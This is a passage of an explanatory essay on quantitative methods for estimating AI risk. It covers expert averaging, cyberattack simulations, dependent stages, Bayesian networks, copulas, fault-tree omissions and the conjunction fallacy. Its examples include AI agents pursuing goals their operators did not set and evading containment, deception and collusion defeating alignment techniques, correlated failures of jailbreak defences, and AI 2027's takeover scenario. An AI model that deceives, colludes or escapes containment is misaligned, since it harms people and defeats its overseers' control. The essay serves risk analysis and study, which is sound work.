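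The 18.7% and 1.6% figures differ in how they summarise the estimates, as well as in how they treat uncertainty. Froolow got the 18.7% by averaging each step with the geometric mean of odds. Ordinary averages at each step multiply to 9.7%, and the ordinary average of the 5,000 simulated products is also about 9.7%, so the simulation left the mean unchanged, as in the running example. The 1.6% comes from summarising very lopsided results by a measure close to their middle.

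That measure is also sensitive to a few low answers. When Froolow reran the simulation without the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Mixing different people's answers also affects the result, as it does when an analyst averages experts stage by stage. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raised the mean to about 17%.

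### Which average a decision needs

Readers of the essay objected that someone who has to act on the risk of a single event needs the mean. As with the analyst who had two rival theories, the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean of the risks in the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. Froolow's own results put this mean above 1.6%. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to it.

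The alien case is different because it concerns a count, and the average of a count can be far from any possible outcome. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet there would be an even chance of seeing nobody. But when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability of harm, its average is the overall probability of harm.

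Using the median instead of the mean can reverse a decision. Suppose the harm in the running example would cost $100 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would certainly prevent it. At the mean probability of 2%, the safeguard saves $2 billion on average, so it is worth buying. At the median of 0.76%, it appears to save only $760 million, so an analyst who used the median would reject it.

Froolow replied that the spread helps people find out which kind of world they are in. For example, a homeowner hears that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that one bad electrician wired some of the houses, which have a 50% chance, and that the others have a 1% chance. Knowing only the 10% figure, the homeowner might have bought expensive insurance, but would now first find out who did the wiring.

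In the safeguard example, buying the safeguard without further research leaves an average gain of $1 billion. If the analyst could first learn which of the eight rows is true, the safeguard would be worth buying only in the last three, and the average gain would be about $1.36 billion. Research that settled all three numbers before the purchase would therefore be worth up to $360 million.

Both sides of this exchange are right, since they are answering different questions. It is less clear whether a survey can answer Froolow's question. One respondent might say 50% because a step really does depend on chance, and another because the step is either nearly certain or nearly impossible and nobody yet knows which. Research would help a lot in the second case and hardly at all in the first, but the survey would record the same answer for both. The spread among the 42 respondents measures how much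 they disagree, and it shows which worlds are possible only if each respondent has, in effect, described one.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The cyber study by Murray and colleagues applies simulation on a larger scale, with nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model combines the four factors of their risk formula (attackers, attempts, success and damage) into an expected loss in dollars per year. The estimates with AI depend on the hardest task an AI can complete in one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 problems of the kind set in hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

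Each model was run without AI, with the best systems of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI able to do every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected loss was higher with the 2025 systems than without AI, and the largest relative increase was for phishing. Expected loss rose again with the hypothetical AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect in every model except the ransomware model that the nine experts worked on.

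The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the expected loss fell. One reason, given in the language model's reasoning, was that existing AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The other was that the language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers a mean even if the best guess does not fall. In the PERT example above, suppose the best guess for damage rises from $2 million to $2.5 million while the highest value drops from $30 million to $6 million. The mean falls from $6.5 million to $2.8 million. A reader would conclude that AI made attacks less harmful, but the mean fell only because the estimator became more confident.

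In nearly all the models, the distribution became wider and flatter as the assumed AI became more capable. With the human experts' answers on ransomware, at least three-quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean, so an organisation that plans for the typical result would prepare for much less than the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, partly because the language model's estimates are still experimental.

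Even a well-made range from such a model doesn't show how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues write that their method is meant partly to support claims such as being 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Expected damage is an average over good and bad years, so one disastrous year could cost far more than the top of the range. Experts find the size and likelihood of such extremes hard to judge, according to the cyber study, which suggests modelling them separately.

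The range also leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. The model assumes that all parameters are independent, which its developers call a limiting assumption in a discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of the work for general readers. A critic there points out that heavy losses, for example, would push companies to improve their defences. He would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they could allow for such reactions. The developers answer that experts asked such a broad question might each imagine a different scenario. They would like to try both methods and compare the results, but have not yet had the time or money.

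The critic also points out that if experts agree on all the narrow questions and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model that connects those questions. A simulation that uses only their narrow answers will then report a range that is too small.

### Which stage's range matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows how much of the uncertainty in the product comes from each stage. The simplest version moves one stage's probability from its low value to its high value and holds the others at their averages. The last column below gives, for each stage, the share of the product's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned only that stage's true value.

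| Stage | Range | Product at the low value | Product at the high value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 8% |
| B | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 29% |
| C | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 32% |

C has by far the narrowest range, with a width of only 0.16, but it moves the result most. A's range is two and a half times as wide and moves the result half as much. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the effect of a range depends on its width relative to its average, and C could be anything from a fifth of its average to nearly twice its average. A is the stage that a survey of companies and utilities could most easily settle, but fixing it at 0.5 would narrow the bounds on the total only from 0.06%–8.8% to 0.1%–6.3%.

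The shares add up to 69%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations, since a high value at one stage raises the product more when the other stages are high too. Varying one stage at a time misses this effect. If all three numbers are at their high values, the risk is 8.8%, which exceeds a limit of 4%. Every product in the table above is within that limit, so an analyst who relied on the table alone might wrongly report that no plausible error would breach the limit.

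A range can also be very wide and barely affect the total. Suppose the analyst adds a second path, in which agents faithfully carry out a disastrous order, with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, but the path adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to a total of about 2%. Working for months to narrow the range would be a waste unless the top might be too low.

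These rankings can be fragile when several inputs have similar effects. Froolow looked for the step that best separates worlds with a risk below 3% from those with a risk above 35%. One version of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign, but the summary of a later version gives humanity's ability to stop an AI that already has substantial resources. This change would have led a funder relying on the ranking to fund different research.

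For the nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues ask which factor is responsible for the rise in risk and, separately, which is responsible for the uncertainty about it. They measure each factor's share of the rise with Shapley values, which divide a joint effect fairly among its causes. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the earlier invented example, where an AI tool doubled both the number of attempts and the probability of one step, each change would account for half of the fourfold rise. No factor was consistently the main cause across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause in any of them.

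To compare how much each factor added to the uncertainty, they measured how far the whole distribution of losses would shift if they knew that factor exactly. All four factors contributed about equally. Better data on just one of them, such as the number of criminal groups, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about total losses.

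## Allowing for stages that share causes

The ranges above rest on the assumption that learning B's probability was high would not help predict C's. That assumption is convenient but often false, because one fact about the world can raise the probabilities of several stages at once. If AI systems are hard to align, for example, agents are more likely to pursue goals of their own, and those agents may also be harder to contain.

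### One hidden fact behind two stages

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and nobody yet knows which. If it is hard, B and C take the high values from the invented ranges above, 0.7 and 0.18. If it is easy, they take the low values, 0.1 and 0.02. The difficulty of alignment doesn't affect which permissions operators grant, so A stays at 0.5. The table covers a thousand possible futures.

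| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators grant wide permissions (A) | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Some agents also pursue their own goals (A and B) | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| Nobody contains them in time (A, B and C) | 31.5 | 0.5 | 32 |

The harm happens in 32 futures out of a thousand, or 3.2%, where multiplying the averages gave 2%. The difference arises at the second row. Alignment is hard in half of the futures with A, but in 175 of the 200 futures with A and B, which is 87.5%. The probability of C given A and B is therefore

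0.875 × 0.18 + 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.16,

and the chain gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.16 = 3.2%.

The chain rule still holds here, but it requires P(C|A,B), and the 0.10 is the defenders' chance of failing averaged over both worlds, before anyone knows whether B has happened. An expert could easily give that number by thinking about how good defenders are in general, even if the question mentioned B. But another expert might say 0.10 after allowing for what B implies about alignment. In that case the 2% is right, and an analyst who then corrected for the shared cause would count it twice.

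The mean of the product of two uncertain numbers is the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures how much they move together. B is always 0.3 away from its average and C is always 0.08 away, in the same direction, so their covariance is 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024. Adding this to 0.4 × 0.1 gives 0.064, and multiplying by stage A's probability of 0.5 gives 3.2% again. If A moved with them too, at 0.7 in the bad world and 0.3 in the good one, the total would be 4.4%. This could happen if the hidden fact was that a hurried industry grants permissions freely and neglects safety.

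A shared cause can also lower the total. Perhaps people who found alignment hard would spend far more on containment, making C 0.02 in the hard world and 0.18 in the easy one. The probability of the harm would then be only 0.8%.

Including the shared cause also changes what an analyst infers from a near miss. Suppose that A and B happen and the defenders succeed. Their success lowers the probability that alignment is hard only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.4%. If a similar incident followed, the defenders would still have a 15.7% chance of failing. An analyst who treated the stages as unrelated would put that chance at 10%, and might lower it further after the success.

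### When nobody knows how the stages are related

Sometimes an analyst has only the overall probability of each event, perhaps from separate surveys, and no idea how the events are connected. Simple limits still apply. All the events can't happen together more often than the least likely of them happens alone, so the smallest probability is an upper limit. For the lower limit, consider the ways the path could fail. The probability that at least one of n events doesn't happen is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of not happening. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives

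P(all n events) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

Three events with a probability of 0.5 each can therefore have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.5 if a single fact decides all three, 0 if two of them rule each other out, and 0.125, their product, if they are independent. The range for ten events at 0.9 is wider, from 0 to 0.9. Multiplying gives about 0.35, the figure that makes long chains look so improbable in discussions of the multiple-stage fallacy, but its accuracy depends heavily on what each 0.9 is conditional on. Three events at 0.95 have a much narrower range, from 0.85 to 0.95.

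If the 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the running example were overall probabilities, these limits would put the total between 0 and 10%. That range is too wide for most purposes, but the upper limit can sometimes settle a question. If one event in the chain is well known to be rare, the whole chain must be at least as rare, however the stages are related.

### Three ways to model the dependence

Most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent. In their report on the expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified. They expect the capabilities of language models to rise together. A language model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. In a chain with a stage for each of these tasks, the model's general ability would then be a shared cause of both stages.

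The simplest remedy is to name the cause, as the example did with alignment. The analyst runs the chain once for each world and averages the results. This takes six numbers instead of three, and it shows where research would help. The total would rise from 3.2% to 6.3% if researchers established that alignment was hard, and fall to 0.1% if they established that it was easy. But the experts have to agree on what "hard" means, and the method leaves out any shared cause that nobody thought of.

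A Bayesian network extends this to many causes. The analyst draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and gives each variable a table with its probability for every combination of its causes. If H stands for hard alignment, the network for the running example is

P(H, A, B, C) = P(H) × P(A) × P(B|A,H) × P(C|A,B,H).

There is no arrow between H and A, which assumes that alignment doesn't affect permissions. The full network needs 14 numbers because it also covers the futures without A or B. It can then be used to reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes. For example, someone who learns that the harm has happened can infer a 98% probability that alignment was hard.

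The tables soon become unmanageable. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and each further cause doubles the number. A standard network also can't contain a loop, as when early signs of B lead operators to withdraw the permissions in A. The analyst can avoid the loop by making separate copies of A and B for each year, so that B in 2027 affects A in 2028, but every copy needs its own table.

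The remaining approach leaves the causes unnamed and specifies only how strongly the numbers move together. In the running example, if r is the correlation between the probabilities of B and C, the total is

2% + 1.2% × r.

It is 2% when the correlation r is 0, 2.6% when r is 0.5, and 3.2% when r is 1, the case in which alignment fully determines both numbers.

With ranges of other shapes, the analyst can use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies copulas to processes in which AI does some of the work. They rest on Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution F can be written as

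F(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

where F₁ to Fₙ are the separate distributions and K is the copula. The analyst can therefore keep each expert's range exactly as it is and choose the dependence afterwards. In a simulation, a draw from near the top of B's range can then make a draw from near the top of C's range more likely.

Perrier works through the example of a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and taking them to the customer. Introducing AI into one stage changes the distribution for that stage and may also change how the stages are correlated. If the company used the same AI model for all three, one fault could affect all of them. Perrier also uses Markov chains, in which a system moves between states such as normal operation, partial failure and repair. These chains can contain loops, which Bayesian networks cannot, but each move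 depends only on the present state. A repaired system therefore behaves in the model as if it had never failed, unless the analyst adds a separate state for systems that have failed before.

| Remedy | Numbers the analyst needs | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Named common cause | The probability of each world, and of each affected stage within it | Covers only causes that somebody has named |
| Bayesian network | A table of probabilities for every variable | Tables grow exponentially, and loops need extra variables |
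| Correlations or a copula | A range for each stage, and a correlation for each pair | Ten parameters have 45 pairs, and the numbers give no reason for the dependence |

The 45 correlations also have to be consistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Experts who estimate the pairs separately can easily break this rule. The choice of copula is another problem, because two copulas with the same correlation can give different probabilities that the most extreme values occur together. Touzet and colleagues regard copulas as flexible but mathematically demanding. They consider networks easier to read, but think the arrows represent strong assumptions that are hard to check fully.

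Jackson and colleagues warn that extra parameters for dependence can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. For a chain of only a few stages, one or two named causes are probably the best choice. An expert can explain why alignment would affect both B and C, whereas hardly anyone has grounds for choosing a correlation of 0.6 over 0.3.

### A network for cyber risk thresholds

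AI developers publish thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most of these thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs with vague wording, such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. They propose a Bayesian network that would give a probability for each level of risk, for instance from low to intolerable.

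Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They break it into variables and work through the case of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal information or get into a network. In their example diagram, attack variables, such as the AI's command of language, and defence variables, such as email filtering, together determine the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram is an illustration, and they don't use it to estimate the actual risk.

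Phishing is a good case for a network because better AI helps both attackers and defenders. In a 2024 experiment that the white paper cites, 54% of people clicked on messages from an automated system, about the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Models have improved greatly since then, but the same progress can still make both messages more convincing and filters more accurate.

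Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that attackers and defenders are equally likely to have a strong or a weak AI model. With the strong one, 80% of phishing messages are convincing and the filter misses 10% of those. With the weak one, 30% are convincing and the filter misses 30% of those. A message is then both convincing and missed with probability

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.5%.

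Multiplying the averages, 55% and 20%, would give 11%. Ignoring the shared cause made the risk estimate too low in the running example, but here it makes the estimate too high. An analyst therefore can't allow for dependence by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction.

The white paper also describes a way to fill the tables when data are scarce. The method treats an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary cases, with more cases the more confident the expert is. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, with a weight of 20 cases, which is equivalent to 6 successes in 20 attacks. If 15 of the next 30 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes 21 in 50, or 42%.

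Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. This seems to overstate the difference, since Murray and colleagues ran their simulations largely on estimates from experts and a language model, and a network also needs numerical inputs. The clearer advantage of a network is that the modeller has to draw arrows showing which variables depend on which.

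The proposal is a long way from practical use. There is no standard method for turning the result of a laboratory test into a probability for the network. Much of the data would come from reports by companies that sell security products, which have an incentive to exaggerate threats. Someone has to keep reviewing the network's arrows as well as its numbers. There are also no records of intolerable AI risks to check the output against. As a partial check, the white paper suggests giving the network only earlier data and seeing whether it predicts later incidents. A possible test case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

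### Whether protections fail together

Stage C may depend on several protections, all of which have to fail before the agents do severe harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the probability of this depends on whether the failures are related. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability stays at 0.1, and the ten techniques are worse than a single one that fails with probability 0.01.

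Reliability engineers describe the cases in between with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. If that share is 10%, there is a 1% chance that all ten techniques fail at once. That is a hundred million times the figure for independent failures, and adding more techniques of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

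- RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- RLAIF uses ratings from another AI, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue.
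- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

They then judged whether each technique could fail under each of seven conditions, and the table says "yes" where it could. "Emergent misalignment" is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other ways.

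| Technique | Safety costs too much | AI advances very far or suddenly | Deception emerges early | AI systems collude | Emergent misalignment | Checking work is as hard as doing it | Training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
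| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all fit easily into the way companies already train models, which makes them cheap to use but also gives them almost the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because bad generalisation is the only condition that clearly affects both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

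They call the analysis exploratory, and the table is a set of judgements, some of them unsettled. For instance, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table. A "yes" means only that the technique has some real chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with identical rows could still fail on different occasions, so the table can't supply a correlation for a risk model.

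The table does help an analyst decide which shared causes to name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deception has a 5% chance of emerging early. Three similar techniques each fail 80% of the time if it does and about 6.3% of the time if it doesn't, so each fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, all three fail together with probability 2.6%, compared with 0.1% if each failed 10% of the time regardless of deception. Adding a fourth similar technique lowers the 2.6% only to 2.0%. A technique whose failures were unrelated to deception would lower it by as much even if it failed 79% of the time. This supports Dung and Mai's advice to prioritize techniques that fail for different reasons, often even over more reliable ones.

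Researchers have made some measurements of how simpler protections fail together, using the filters and other defences meant to stop people from tricking a chatbot into giving harmful answers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test in which every pair of defences that researchers could compare tended to fail together, and the defences as a group failed more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 71% of the association between the defences' failures came from the requests themselves, because the unprotected model gave in to some requests much more readily than to others.

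Using different AI models for different protections may help less than one would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions shared failures. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

If requests vary in difficulty, an analyst who has only an average failure rate for each layer can repeat the two-world calculation. The analyst sorts the test requests into easy and hard groups, multiplies the layers' failure rates within each group, and averages the two products, weighted by how common each group is. Testing all the layers together on the same requests is better, since that also captures the dependence that difficulty doesn't explain.

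## Finding the outcomes that the chain leaves out

A shared cause changes the probability of a path without adding new ones. The running example still leaves out futures in which severe harm comes from agents with narrow permissions, or from agents that do exactly what their operators tell them.

To count those futures, the analyst needs to define the end event without specifying the path to it. The wording suggested earlier had agents "pursuing goals that their operators did not set" cause 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which excludes harm from agents pursuing goals their operators did set. From here on, "severe harm" means that AI agents cause that many deaths or that much damage, however it happens.

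### An estimate for every "no" branch

Futures can leave the chain at A, B or C. For each exit, the analyst should ask how likely severe harm still is. The answers in this table are invented.

| Future | Probability | Chance of severe harm in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators don't grant wide permissions | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| They do, but no agents pursue their own goals | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
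| Some agents do, and defenders contain them | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody contains them in time | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **4%** |

The total is twice the chain's 2%. The calculation uses the law of total probability. If the futures F₁ to Fₙ don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen, the probability of harm H is

P(H) = P(F₁) × P(H|F₁) + … + P(Fₙ) × P(H|Fₙ).

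An analyst who reports 2% as the risk of severe harm has put a zero in every row but the last. Few people would defend those zeros if asked about them one at a time, so the law is a useful check because it requires a separate estimate of harm for every "no" branch. The table still has one zero that needs justifying, in the row where defenders contain the agents that pursue their own goals. Other agents on the same networks may still carry out a disastrous order. If severe harm is 5% likely in those futures too, the row adds 0.9 percentage points and the total becomes 4.9%.

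Analysts who don't want to commit to such estimates can instead calculate how large the chance of harm in each branch would have to be to matter. Futures without wide permissions would add as much risk as the chain if they had a 4% chance of severe harm, since 0.5 × 4% = 2%. The figure is 6.7% for futures with A but without B, and 11% for those in which the defenders succeed. A more probable branch needs a smaller chance of harm to matter, so the audit should start with the most probable "no" branch, which is often the one that people assume is safe.

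Filling in the rows can also change which safeguard looks best. On the chain alone, halving the probability of A is exactly as good as halving the probability of C, since either one cuts 2% to 1%. In the full table, halving C lowers the total from 4% to 3%, while halving A lowers it to 2.5%, because it also prevents some of the harm from obedient agents with wide permissions. (This assumes that futures moved out of A would be as safe as the others without it.)

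### What people do with a missing branch

An expert's estimate for a "no" branch depends on which outcomes come to mind. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a version missing three of the named branches. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

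Students who noticed that branches were missing from a pruned tree would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average share that each group assigned to that category. The last column adds up the shares that people with the full tree assigned to "all other problems" and to the missing branches.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | "Other" if people had adjusted fully |
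|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students who saw the pruned tree should have made "other" six times as large to cover the missing branches, but they didn't quite double it. They gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same pattern, and people with a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. This last result is more worrying for AI risk because it suggests that leaving out a route can lower people's estimate of the total risk.

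The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. The difference could be chance, since only 29 mechanics took part across both versions. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though even they didn't adjust fully.

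People may show this bias because they don't think of the missing causes, because they are unsure where a cause belongs, or because they trust whoever drew the tree to include everything important. Someone unsure of the categories might, for example, file a faulty starter cable under "battery" when the tree has no branch for the starting system. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested these explanations by observing separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them, and by varying how credible the tree's cover story was. Failure to think of causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories added to it. Credibility explained none of the bias. A note warning that a risk model's list is incomplete will therefore probably do little good, because readers need examples of what is missing.

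Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. A tree of AI risks with four branches for rogue agents and one for human misuse may therefore lead an expert to give more weight to rogue agents before anyone has discussed the evidence.

### Detailed stories and AI 2027

People tend to underrate outcomes that nobody describes, and they can judge a detailed scenario more probable than logic allows. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second scenario can't be more probable than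 the first, because it includes the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

This is the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters in the first group made much the same mistake as the students with the pruned tree. Their estimate should have included the Polish route, but apparently few of them thought of it.

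In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 85% of students who read a short description of a woman called Linda thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics reply that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", but that can't explain the result from Istanbul, where each group saw only one version. How analysts ask the question does matter, though. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about heart attacks, 65% of people made the same error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Asking experts to imagine a thousand futures and count how many fit each scenario takes little effort and may reduce this error.

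*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors in April 2025, is a good test of how to read a detailed story about AI risk. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. The story has a single path until late that year, when researchers at the leading company find evidence that its AI is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a very small group holds it.

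The co-authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending either ending. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would come next, and found that working out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for such AI, and that their median dates were later.

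A story that makes 20 successive claims, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 12% chance of coming true in full. A low probability for *AI 2027* exactly as written is therefore not a flaw in its forecasting, and we can infer little from it about how likely a similar disaster is. But if events could go one of two ways at each of 20 points, there would be more than a million possible histories, and *AI 2027* describes two of them.

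A reader can easily make both mistakes at once. The detail may make the story's path seem too likely, while outcomes it leaves out, such as a long stall in progress or a disaster caused by criminals with a stolen model, seem too unlikely. These errors push the reader's estimate of the total risk in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which would be larger. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a sensible way to collect more of them. A reader can do some of this alone by asking at each step of the story what else could happen, and how likely severe harm would then be.

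### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers argued at length about omitted branches after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Critics objected that the study's trees could include only accidents the engineers had thought of, so any omission would make the estimated probability too low.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, seven months before the final study appeared, illustrates their concern. It damaged all five of the plant's emergency systems for cooling the core because their electrical cables ran close together. The five systems were therefore not five independent chances to prevent a meltdown.

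The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the committee was "certain that the error bands are understated" but couldn't say by how much. It blamed too little data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues add that the engineers had set their ranges by a method known to produce overconfidence. In experiments, when people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true values, 20% to 50% of the true values fall outside them.

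The committee accepted that no tree can include everything and asked for reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. The study also contained cautious assumptions that raised the estimate, so the committee couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and it did not side with the critics on the total.

AI risk modellers face the same objection and have much less to say in reply. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, because each covers only a small part of what could go wrong. Even in cybersecurity, where researchers have good lists of attacks, coverage is partial, and nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues think such models are still useful for finding the main paths and comparing safeguards,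 but less suited to showing that a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound.

Both conclusions can fail. The table for the running example shows that a comparison of safeguards can be wrong if one of them also acts on the omitted branches, as limiting permissions does. A partial model gives a lower bound only if the numbers in it aren't too high. If the true probability of C were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the path would contribute 0.2%, and the other branches would have to add at least 1.8 points for 2% to be a lower bound.

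### Searching for what is missing

Wisakanto and colleagues want to stop assessors from starting with the dangers everyone already talks about, so their framework lists an AI system's aspects under four headings: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors go through the list and look for hazards from each aspect and from combinations of them. They also consider what could go wrong if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it.

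The question about being bad at something would help with the running example. Stage B covers agents that pursue the wrong goals, perhaps very competently. An agent that shuts down a healthy substation because it misread a sensor has the right goal, so it falls in a "no" branch. If hundreds of operators use the same AI model, their agents might all make that mistake on the same day.

Assessors also trace harms backwards from an area of society to the features of an AI system that could cause them. Suppose they start with payment networks that stop working for a week. Rogue agents could cause this failure, but so could a criminal who takes control of obedient agents, or a software fault that staff can't repair because they have forgotten how to run the networks without AI.

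That loss of skill has no single date, so a tree made of incidents could easily miss it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a much larger version, in which people gradually hand important decisions to AI, lose the ability to make them, and end up with no realistic way to take them back. This need not involve any acute disaster. They give no probabilities, but they treat this path separately from those that begin with misaligned AI or with someone misusing a system that works as intended, and they point out that blocking one step on one path still leaves alternative routes to examine.

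A list can remind assessors only of what somebody put on it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned with catastrophes that nobody has imagined. They divide all possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of, and propose a repeated process to move events out of the last group:

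1. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures, and the process starts again.

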